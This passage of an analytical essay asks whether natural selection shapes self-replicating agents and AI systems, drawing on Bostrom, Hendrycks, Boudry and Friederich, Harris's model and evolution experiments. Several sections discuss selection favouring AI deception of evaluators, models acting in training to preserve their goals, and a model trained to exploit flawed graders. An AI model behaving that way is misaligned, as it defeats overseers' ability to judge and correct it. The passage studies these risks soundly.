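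For types like these, exact copying is an advantage. Suppose that locusts multiply 1% faster than everyone else, but one in a hundred of their copies stops pursuing growth. The two effects almost cancel, so the locusts stay rare. With perfect copying, they avoid that loss and can go from one in a million to outnumbering everyone else a million to one in the usual 2,780 generations.

### New variants from perfect copies

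Even a population that began with no locusts could acquire some. Bostrom accepts that advanced agents could make copying errors negligible, but says that these errors are only one source of novelty. Uploads that share mental modules could combine them in ways nobody had tried. With a hundred modules on the market, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, and each combination might behave in ways its parts did not. Adding or strengthening an ability in an existing mind could also have effects that are hard to foresee, as could ordinary maturing or encountering a persuasive idea.

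In biology, offspring inherit little of what their parents learn. An upload's copy would start with everything the original had learned, including any change in how much it valued leisure. An error-correcting code would preserve that change as faithfully as the rest of the mind. Freitas and Merkle say that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more sources and pass more of it to their offspring.

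Such changes can matter even without any difference in growth. If one in a thousand copies of agents that enjoy life turned into joyless maximisers in each generation, and none ever changed back, the first group's share would halve in about 693 generations. The second term of the Price equation describes this effect, and Bostrom notes that only an equal flow in the other direction could offset it. He suggests that agents might make safety pacts. Before changing itself, an agent would give a trusted friend, or a copy of its earlier self, the power to reverse any change that it would not have approved of beforehand. That might catch a sudden change of values, but a slow one would be harder to detect if the friend was changing too.

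Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent every unwanted variant without banning experiment, enhancement and social reorganisation. He calls a world with such bans "fossilized" and thinks it undesirable in itself. He would still accept laws against particular dangerous designs, but only as a supplement to other measures. His argument shows that new variants would probably keep appearing in any society that learns. It doesn't show that many of them would grow faster than their neighbours. How quickly competition did harm would depend on how often that happened.

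### Which futures exact copying prevents

Exact copying is a good reason to doubt that well-designed machines would drift by accident into goo, or that goo would slowly become cunning. Encrypted blueprints, brittle parts and a shortage of free atoms would allow almost no evolution. But someone could still build goo on purpose, and exact copying would then make the result permanent. This permanence is what frightens Yudkowsky most about gray goo, because it could eat the whole Earth and "nothing interesting would happen afterward". Without imperfect copying, the first replicators on Earth, which were also mindless, would never have had descendants who could enjoy music.

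Exact copying would weaken the broader hypothesis about competition much less. If nobody could learn or redesign anything, selection would end with the most competitive of the types that existed at the start, which might fall far short of the single hyper-optimised strategy in the homogeneity claim. The outcome would still be bad if that type was a locust. Intelligent replicators could also improve without copying errors, by deliberately redesigning their successors, as people redesign companies, and then copying each improvement exactly. Encryption would not prevent this if the replicators held the key.

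## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

AI systems are the closest thing we have to replicators that help redesign themselves. Companies run many copies of each system, build new versions from old ones, and retire those that few people use. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection already acts on AI systems, and that the most successful ones will therefore tend to be selfish.

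Hendrycks relied on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another, some models gain far more users than others, and each company develops new models from its earlier ones. Lewontin's conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software.

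The harder question is what selection would favour. Hendrycks expected competition to push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents got the best results. An agent that will break a rule when it can get away with it has more options than one that never breaks it, so it should sometimes get better results, and more people will adopt it. Altruism can evolve among animals, mainly because they help relatives or exchange favours. Hendrycks thought neither mechanism would protect us, since AI systems are not our relatives and would gain little from our help once they could do everything better than we can.

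### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

In evolutionary biology, behaviour is selfish if it helps an individual multiply at the expense of others. Hendrycks used the word in this sense, and didn't suppose that a selfish AI must intend anything. In everyday speech, selfish people care only about themselves. A mother who goes hungry to feed her baby is not selfish in the everyday sense, but her behaviour helps spread her own genes, so a biologist need not count it as altruism.

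If people mostly copy AI systems that really care about their users, selection will favour that care, just as it has favoured mothers' care for their children. People might delete a system that cared only about its own survival. So even if selection always favours whatever spreads best, we can't tell what AI systems will want until we know what determines which of them spread.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use cocker spaniels to show how the two senses of "selfish" can mislead. Breeders favor floppy ears simply because they like them. Someone could describe the genes for those ears as cunning agents that trick breeders into copying them, which is not strictly false but explains nothing. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI selfish in the full sense only if its own continued existence was one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.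 A chess program that plays to win does not qualify, because it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build agents that have such a conception, because those agents will be more powerful.

### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are easy to meet. To show how much evolving populations can differ, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places each population in a "Darwinian space". Each axis is one respect in which evolution can be more or less like the textbook case, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Wild animals are close to the textbook case. Empires can outgrow their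 rivals, but they are far from it because they don't have distinct offspring. Most computer viruses spread widely, but they are also far from it because they don't mutate.

AI development differs from the textbook case on several axes:

| Axis | Typical wild population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Largely changes that engineers choose |
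| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating, with nobody in charge | Decisions by developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to their argument. They think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. His premises require only Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding meets as well as life in the wild. But his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave unequal numbers of puppies, yet selection has made most of them gentle, because people kill dogs that attack humans or at least stop them from breeding.

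Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for how well they kill, much as some people breed dogs to fight.

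In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the instincts that domestic animals inherited from their wild ancestors. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Boudry thinks developers should aim for machines without any instinct for self-preservation.

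Competition between companies might undo all this if it forced them to release whatever sold best. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected commercial pressure to erode its standards. Boudry extends the point to rival governments, which want powerful weapons but not ones that would turn on them.

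The comparison with airlines is too favorable to AI, because everyone notices a plane crash, while customers may never notice that an AI assistant has misled them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and its own engineers don't understand its inner workings. They compare these engineers to farmers before modern genetics, who bred crops successfully without knowing how inheritance worked but sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

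The potatoes are a bigger problem for the argument than Boudry and Friederich allow, because the growers chose their plants deliberately and still got a trait that none of them wanted. People can select carefully for the traits they inspect and have no control over the rest. Darwin recognised an intermediate case of this sort, which he called unconscious selection.

Hendrycks's defenders can add that an AI might learn to hide selfish motives from whoever is selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so this doesn't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

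They do agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing power. Selection could then make the systems dominating and dangerous. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version called Robotic Park, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors.

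Even then, Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last, because beings so intelligent would presumably plan their own evolution. But agents can each plan their own successors without controlling how the whole population evolves. Suppose a thousand AI systems design their successors, and one wants successors that do nothing but expand. If these grow even slightly faster than the others, they will eventually take over. The other 999 systems might hate this outcome, even though each got the successors it planned.

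### Programs on a branching tree

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled a case between selective breeding and natural selection in the wild, in which AI systems design their own successors but people decide how much computing power each design gets.

Standard models of biological evolution assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The range of possible designs is also effectively endless, because the number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Harris therefore pictured the possible programs as an infinite tree. Evolution starts from one program at the root, each branch leads to a program that the previous one might produce, and no program appears twice.

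People in the model can't change which designs a program produces or how likely each one is. They control only its fitness, here the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. In each generation,

copies of a successor = copies of its parent × the parent's fitness × the probability of that design

A small example starts with 100 copies of a root program that has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design program A or program B. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

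| Generation | A and its descendants | B and its descendants | Share of B's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 40% |
| 4 | 150 | 200 | 57% |
| 10 | 150 | 12,800 | 99% |

Program A was three times as fit as program B, and its line still dwindled to almost nothing. To capture this, Harris defined the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation in the long run:

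g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Z(s) is the number of descendants that one copy has after s generations, and g is the value that the s-th root of Z(s) approaches as s grows. For program A, Z(s) is always 3. The s-th root of 3 falls from 1.12 after ten generations to 1.01 after a hundred, so g is 1. For program B, Z(s) doubles in every generation after the first, so g is 2. If two lines make up the whole population, the one with the higher g takes over.

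A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because everything the descendant achieves also counts towards the ancestor's line. A line's best prospects can therefore only stay the same or get worse. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1 and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. The root's less fit successor has a fitness of 0.5, and none of its descendants can exceed 1. By the third generation, 90% of the population descends from its fitter sibling. Only the line that improves at every step survives in the long run, and its fitness approaches 2 without reaching it.

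### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

In this model, selection need not make programs fitter over time. Suppose every program can design only one successor, and that successor is always worse. People could give each generation less computing power, but they would have nothing better to use it for. Fitness could fall to zero. Biology has a milder version of the problem, in which a well-adapted type loses to a less fit type that withstands mutations better, because most mutations ruin the well-adapted type's offspring. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

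Harris found that two conditions together guarantee improvement: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Under these conditions, average fitness converges on the highest value that any line can reach or approach, and almost every program ends up close to that value.

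Suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Programs that are still redesigning themselves lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines in every generation, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.8. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95, an advantage of about 8% per generation. Eventually, locked copies of high-fitness programs crowd out everything else. New and better locked lines may keep branching off, but the share of programs that still experiment shrinks towards zero.

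Locking and an upper limit on fitness both matter. Without locking, if each program had only a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness could rise and fall forever, and its long-run geometric mean might be as low as 10% of the maximum. If fitness had no upper limit, even locking would not be enough. Much fitter new programs could repeatedly outgrow all the old locked copies while most of their own successors failed, keeping useless programs at almost 90% of the population.

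The locking condition is plausible because a developer who keeps an old model's files can run it unchanged for as long as the hardware lasts, which few animal breeders can do. The upper limit is also plausible if people have a finite amount of computing power to allocate. The assumption that a program's fitness stays the same whatever other programs exist is less realistic. It prevents the model from representing a program that does well only while it is rare, or one that gains by damaging a competitor. Harris also left out communication and alliances between AI systems, their responses to what people do, and the merging of designs. Boudry and Friederich expect merging to be common, since developers constantly borrow one another's ideas.

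The convergence result concerns fitness, not design, so it does not support the homogeneity claim. If two locked designs both have a fitness of 2 and start at 60% and 40% of the population, they keep those shares forever, even if one enjoys its work and the other feels nothing. In this model, selection removes only traits that lower fitness, so the survivors would be equally competitive but could differ greatly in what it is like to be them or to live with them.

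### Usefulness to people, and deception

People who hand out computing power presumably hope to get useful programs. Harris let usefulness depend on fitness only on average, so two equally fit programs could differ in usefulness. He proved that if this average changes smoothly with fitness and has finite limits, expected usefulness settles at the average for the fittest programs.

That is reassuring only if the fittest programs are good for people and the harm a program can do is limited. Suppose an ordinary program does 1 unit of good, but one program in a million does 10 million units of harm. The average is then about −9, even though nearly every program is helpful. If the share of harmful programs keeps falling and the harm each can do stays the same, the average eventually recovers, but it never recovers if a single program can do unlimited harm. A catastrophe in an early generation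 might also leave nobody to benefit from later ones.

The result on deception bears most directly on the dispute about breeding. Harris supposed that people judge programs partly by impression, so that fitness is the sum of two parts:

fitness = contribution of real capability + contribution of deception

He also assumed that programs inherit the two traits independently. Under the same two conditions as before, both contributions rise to their maximum values. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, only a program with the maximum of both has a fitness of 13. It outgrows an equally capable honest program by a factor of 1.3 per generation, or nearly 14 after ten generations. If deception contributed less, it would still rise to its maximum, but more slowly. For example, if it added only 0.1 to a capability of 10, deceivers would have the same 1% advantage per generation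 as the locusts in the earlier example.

Deception in this sense includes anything that leads people to overrate a program, whether a lie or a pleasant tone of voice. It requires no motive. Harris treats a program's successors as a mechanical result of its code, not as something it intends.

Boudry and Friederich had found no reason for a harmful trait to build up gradually while people remain in charge, but Harris gave one. In the model, selection favours deception even though everyone chooses deliberately and nobody wants to be deceived. Boudry and Friederich's claim that only blind selection produces such traits therefore holds only if "blind" includes selection by people who can't see what they are choosing.

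But the model assumes that deception increases fitness. If people catch deceptive systems often enough and stop running them, deception lowers fitness on average and, by the same mathematics, selection removes it. Whether selection favors or removes deception in AI systems depends on how well developers can detect it and whether they act on what they find.

Harris provisionally advises basing programs' reproduction on measurable performance at a well-defined task rather than on human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the measurement, but they would no longer gain an advantage by fooling people. This advice is hard to reconcile with Boudry's reliance on customers to reward safe and accurate AI, since customers usually judge by impression.

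### How far AI systems now shape their successors

Harris assumed that AI systems design their successors entirely by themselves. In 2026 they do part of this work, and their share is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement may be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents.

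An AI system can do research tasks without deciding what the next model will be like. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes where OpenAI's researchers said their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One interviewee had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last much longer.

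In terms of Harris's model, AI systems have begun to influence which designs appear, while people still decide which ones get computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. Agents rarely did high-level planning. A developer is still acting as a breeder if it can stop a line of work, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training work to strengthen security and monitoring after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

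Selection also requires traits to pass from one generation to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that AI traits persist more than developers' own documents suggest. OpenAI writes its rules for model behaviour with only the next three months in mind, and Anthropic expects its own to change. Forethought nevertheless expects the behaviour that developers choose now to strongly influence later, more powerful models. If that is right, good traits would last, but bad traits introduced by accident today could also be hard to remove.

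A model could also affect its successors through its behaviour in training. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A language model like GLM-5.3 that considers how its actions in training affect its later behaviour might act to keep its current goals, whether they are good or bad. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also cites evidence that models sometimes act with later versions in mind, and that some describe those versions as their future selves.

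Protecting goals in this way would matter for selection even if every protected goal were kind. A goal that leads a model to resist changes to that goal has a better chance of reaching the next generation than an equally good goal that doesn't. Over many generations, such goals could accumulate without anyone having chosen them. The evidence so far shows that models sometimes take their later versions into account, but it doesn't show that this has made any goal last longer.

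A model's motives are also hard to infer from its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI call a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and behaves accordingly. Their definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a model that had been deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring. Its average shift towards what the grader preferred was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. This shows that training can greatly strengthen a tendency to please the grader, which is the tendency that selection favours in Harris's model. It doesn't show how often the tendency arises in ordinary development, because the researchers set out to produce it.

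### What would show that blind selection was taking over

The most direct evidence would be AI systems reproducing outside human control. If a growing share of the world's computing power ran AI systems that nobody had chosen to start and nobody could stop, those systems would be feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. A single runaway program would be a serious incident but not yet evolution. Selection would need many such programs, inherited differences between them, and enough generations for those that copy themselves faster to become more common.

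Developers could detect a change sooner by running the same tests on each new generation and watching for a trait that becomes more common even though they are trying to remove it. A rise in one generation might be an engineering mistake, but Boudry and Friederich said they had no reason to expect a steady rise over many generations despite repeated attempts to reverse it. Following the Price equation, developers could also measure whether models with more of the trait receive more copies and more computing power. If they do, selection is at work. If the trait rises equally in all models, the cause is more likely to be something in how developers train them.

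Harris's result suggests comparing how much people like each model with how well it does on tasks with checkable answers. If the models that attract users keep getting more persuasive but no more capable, people are probably selecting for the ability to impress them.

It would also be useful to know whether people or AI systems actually make the decisions. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The figures it has released mostly measure how much work agents do. They would show AI systems taking over the design of new variants, but might not show a shift in who selects among them. A better measure of who selects would be how often people reject what the agents recommend, and whether those rejections change which model the company builds next. If managers approved every recommendation for a year, the agents might in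 effect be doing the selecting.

Companies could keep full control over their machines and still be caught in a multipolar trap, in which each releases its most aggressive model because it expects to go bankrupt otherwise. Although people would make every decision, the same kind of model would win as if nobody had chosen. Evidence of this would be several developers releasing systems they had said they would rather hold back, and citing their competitors as the reason.

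## Whether competition makes competitors alike

Strong selection can leave a population diverse. The claim that competition makes competitors alike requires both strong selection and a strategy that beats every rival in every environment. Ecologists understand fairly well when such a strategy exists.

### One sugar, one winner

Suppose sugar trickles steadily into a tank of water, and two kinds of microbe live on it. Type A needs at least 2 units of sugar per litre to maintain its numbers, while type B needs at least 3. At first sugar is plentiful, so both multiply, and the sugar level falls as they eat. Once it drops below 3, type B starts to die out, while type A keeps growing until the level reaches 2. Type B dies out even if it started with a million times as many cells. It also dies out if it grows faster when sugar is abundant, because the sugar doesn't stay abundant.

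Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. It depends on a single limiting resource, constant conditions, and one type keeping the advantage no matter which type is common. If the tank receives two sugars, each type may specialise in one. If the sugar arrives in bursts, type B may gain during each burst what it loses afterwards. And if type A does worse as it becomes more common, it may never take over completely. The earlier calculation for locusts did not include this effect.

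### Hawks, doves and loops

The standard example of an advantage that shrinks is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work in evolutionary biology by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Animals compete in pairs for a prize worth 2 extra offspring. A hawk fights until one side is hurt, and an injury means 4 fewer offspring. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time, for an average of 1.

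| Average payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| a dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, the averages over all meetings are

hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs when p, the share of hawks, is one half. If only 10% are hawks, a hawk averages 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so hawks become more common. If 90% are hawks, a hawk averages −0.7 and a dove 0.1, so doves become more common. The population settles at half hawks, and neither type can eliminate the other.

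This variety does not benefit the animals. Hawks and doves both average 0.5, half of what they would get if they were all doves. The mixture also depends on injuries being severe. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by only 1, hawks would do better than doves at every value of p, and the doves would disappear.

The game has another solution, which matters more for the homogeneity claim. All the animals could be identical, each fighting at random half the time. Any animal would then face the same odds as in a population of half hawks and half doves, so the payoffs favor neither arrangement. Real animals often can't switch roles because their bodies or instincts commit them to one, but an intelligent replicator could switch easily. A galaxy full of locusts that sometimes fought and sometimes backed down might look varied even though they all followed the same rule.

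Rock-paper-scissors has no best pure strategy. Suppose a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, and the population is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Rock averages 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. Paper averages 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5, or −0.2. Paper therefore spreads until scissors does better, and scissors then spreads until rock does better. In the usual model of a very large population, this cycle repeats forever. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the swings die down and each type ends with a third of the population. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the swings grow until one type is almost gone. In a real population, that type may then die out by chance. If scissors dies out, nothing beats paper, so paper takes over.

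Carlsmith had such loops in mind when he denied that competitiveness forms a "coherent hierarchy". He also pointed out that the winner can depend on the place, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If the winner depends on either the opponent, as in a loop, or the place, there need not be one best body or one best fixed plan.

Neither rules out one best agent, though, since a sufficiently clever agent could build sharks for the sea and gorillas for the land. Whether it would outcompete the specialists depends on how much its flexibility slows its growth. If it grows 2% more slowly than each specialist in that specialist's own habitat, the specialists keep their habitats. If the difference is close to zero, it can replace them all.

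### Molecules that only had to multiply

The best-known evidence that competition strips replicators down comes from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube, and they repeated this until they had run 75 reactions. They shortened the time between transfers, eventually to 5 minutes, to favor the molecules that finished copying first.

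A virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme. These genes were useless in the test tube, and after the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce a working virus. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83% of its length. The new RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast by weight, and each molecule was 17% as long, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17). A later paper from the same laboratory gives the original length as 3,600 units and the shortened length as 550. *Technology will destroy human nature* gives a fall from 4,500 to 220, which doesn't match either paper.

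*Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reported that different conditions produced different winners. When one of the four building blocks of RNA was scarce, selection produced a molecule that doubled in 1.16 minutes, while an earlier winner took 1.81 minutes in the same conditions. When the researchers added a drug that interferes with copying, a resistant molecule evolved that doubled in 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for its ancestor.

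Some details suggest that this is not evidence for variety. The molecule that evolved under scarcity also copied faster than the earlier winner when every building block was plentiful, and the drug-resistant molecule was no slower than its ancestor when there was no drug. If special abilities don't make a molecule worse at anything else, one molecule can acquire them all and outcompete the others in every environment. These molecules had probably not yet reached the point where improving one ability meant weakening another.

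Spiegelman's team also supplied the copying enzyme, so the RNA gained nothing by carrying the gene for it. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used an RNA that carries the gene for the main part of its own copying enzyme, and supplied the machinery needed to read the gene. They put the mixture in microscopic droplets of water in oil and let the RNA copy itself for five hours. Then they added four parts of fresh droplets to each part of old ones and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split. They did this 240 times.

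Some copies lost the gene, as Spiegelman's molecules had. They became parasites, which could multiply only where another RNA made the enzyme. During the first 120 rounds, one lineage after another dominated for a while. In roughly the last 50 rounds, however, three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted in fairly steady proportions. The enzyme from one host copied all five lineages. Another host depended mainly on that enzyme, and one parasite could use only that one. The second parasite could use the enzymes of all three hosts.

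Mizuuchi and colleagues ran two repeats, and in both, several hosts and parasites came to coexist, though with different mutations. The repeats branched off from the main experiment at round 76, so they were not fully independent of it. The researchers also put one molecule from each of the five final lineages together in fresh droplets. One host soon disappeared, but the other four molecules were still multiplying when the test ended after 22 rounds. This is good evidence for a lasting mixture of at least four types, and somewhat weaker evidence for five.

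The simulations in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* suggest that parasites help such networks to form, since a host and a parasite could coexist under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could. Replicators in droplets can even grow longer. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, found that two cooperating genes became joined in one molecule, although longer molecules take longer to copy. Theorists had expected this, because joined genes can't be separated by chance when a droplet divides.

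Spiegelman's result seems to depend on someone outside the competition providing what the competitors need. If nobody does, a molecule that sheds everything except what it needs for copying can survive only as long as others make what it no longer makes. Bostrom's outsourcers would face a similar limit, since someone must keep supplying the arithmetic they rent.

### Still flasks and shaken flasks

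Bacteria provide a cleaner test because researchers can change the number of ecological niches while keeping other conditions the same. Rainey and Travisano (1998), in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, grew populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium, from a single type in small flasks of broth. They left some flasks still and shook the others.

Within three days the still flasks contained several types, three of them common. The ancestral smooth type lived in the broth. A type called the wrinkly spreader formed a mat on the surface, where there was more oxygen. The third, the fuzzy spreader, forms rafts at the surface that keep collapsing and sinking, as Ferguson, Bertels and Rainey later found, according to *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*. It had seemed to live at the bottom. In the shaken flasks, where conditions were much the same everywhere,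 no new types appeared. When Rainey and Travisano split already diverse populations between still and shaken flasks, the shaken ones quickly lost most of their variety. It returned when the flasks were left still again.

They then tested whether rarity was an advantage. They mixed two types at about 100 to 1, and a week later the rare type's share had grown in five of the six possible pairings. The exception was that rare fuzzy spreaders couldn't invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Part of the explanation is that a bacterium in the mat gets plenty of oxygen, but once too many join, the mat becomes too heavy and sinks.

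Competition produced variety within each flask, but nearly the same three types appeared in the same order in every flask. Vessels a hundredth of the size resembled one another less, because their smaller populations produced fewer mutants and chance mattered more. Galaxies could be like the flasks, each containing several kinds of replicator that might be the same in every galaxy.

Separate places to live don't guarantee variety either. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, describes 1,000 populations of yeast grown without shaking. Only 10% of them evolved a stable pair of types, one clinging to the wall of the container and the other growing at the bottom.

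The longest experiment of this sort began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move about 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, in flasks with no separate habitats. Even in this simple environment, competition did not leave a single winner in every population. Someone noticed by accident that one population was forming both large and small colonies, as *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* recounts. The two types have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. Both kept evolving, and no third type replaced them.

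Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced the DNA of all twelve populations every 500 generations. In some populations, separate lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations while new mutations continued to spread through each lineage. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that competition between equally lucky mutants can hardly explain this, and that the lineages probably affect each other's environment. Bacteria excrete waste that other bacteria can eat, so a flask with one sugar may soon contain several foods. Conditions also change every day as the bacteria go from plenty to famine.

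Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, rebuilt five helpful mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, singly and in pairs. They ran contests in which the mutant began at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the population. In roughly 80% of the match-ups, the size of the mutant's advantage depended on how common it was, and the advantage usually shrank as the mutant spread.

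Much of this shrinkage occurs because the food runs out sooner when the faster-growing mutant is in the majority. Suppose the mutant grows at a rate of 1.1 an hour and its ancestor at 1.0, and the food lasts until the majority type has multiplied a hundredfold. If the ancestor is the majority, the food lasts ln(100) / 1.0, or 4.6 hours. If the mutant is the majority, it lasts ln(100) / 1.1, or 4.2 hours. The mutant's daily advantage, the difference in growth rates times the hours of growth, falls from 0.46 to 0.42. This effect alone can never reduce the advantage to zero, so it slows the mutant's takeover but doesn't produce a lasting mixture. In the team's simulations, the effects they had measured typically added hundreds of generations to a takeover.

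A mixture lasts only if the advantage reverses, so that each type gains when it is rare. Ascensao and colleagues saw signs of such a reversal in at least two match-ups, and it must have had some other cause. From this small number of cases, they suggested that lasting mixtures may be fairly easy to start. If the locusts' advantage only shrank a little as they spread, they would still win, but more slowly.

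### Programs that fight for memory

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world without chemistry, in which short computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The ancestor was 80 instructions long. The smallest descendant needed only 22 and copied itself almost six times as fast, according to *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine. So far this resembles Spiegelman's experiment.

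But some of the short programs were short because they had lost their copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Hosts then evolved that were immune to these parasites, followed by programs that took processing time from the parasites. At one stage the population was genetically uniform and its members could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded. Ray found that parasites made the community more diverse. A uniform population in Tierra gave new kinds of program something to exploit, and a galaxy full of identical locusts might too.

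A recent experiment is more relevant to designed competitors because a language model, rather than random mutation, changed the programs. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. They began each of 96 runs with a different human-written warrior. In the first round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) produced variants, and the researchers' program selected those that did best against the original. In the full version of the experiment, each later round had to produce a warrior that could beat all the previous winners.

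Over the rounds, the warriors got better at beating human-written programs they had never faced. Warriors from separate runs, which had started from different programs and had no contact, also became more alike in behaviour but not in code. The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by pooling many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

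They also counted loops, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Loops were common when each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, but there were 77% fewer when it had to beat the last ten. Competitors that keep records of everyone who ever beat them may therefore be less likely to get into loops, and we would expect intelligent locusts to keep such records.

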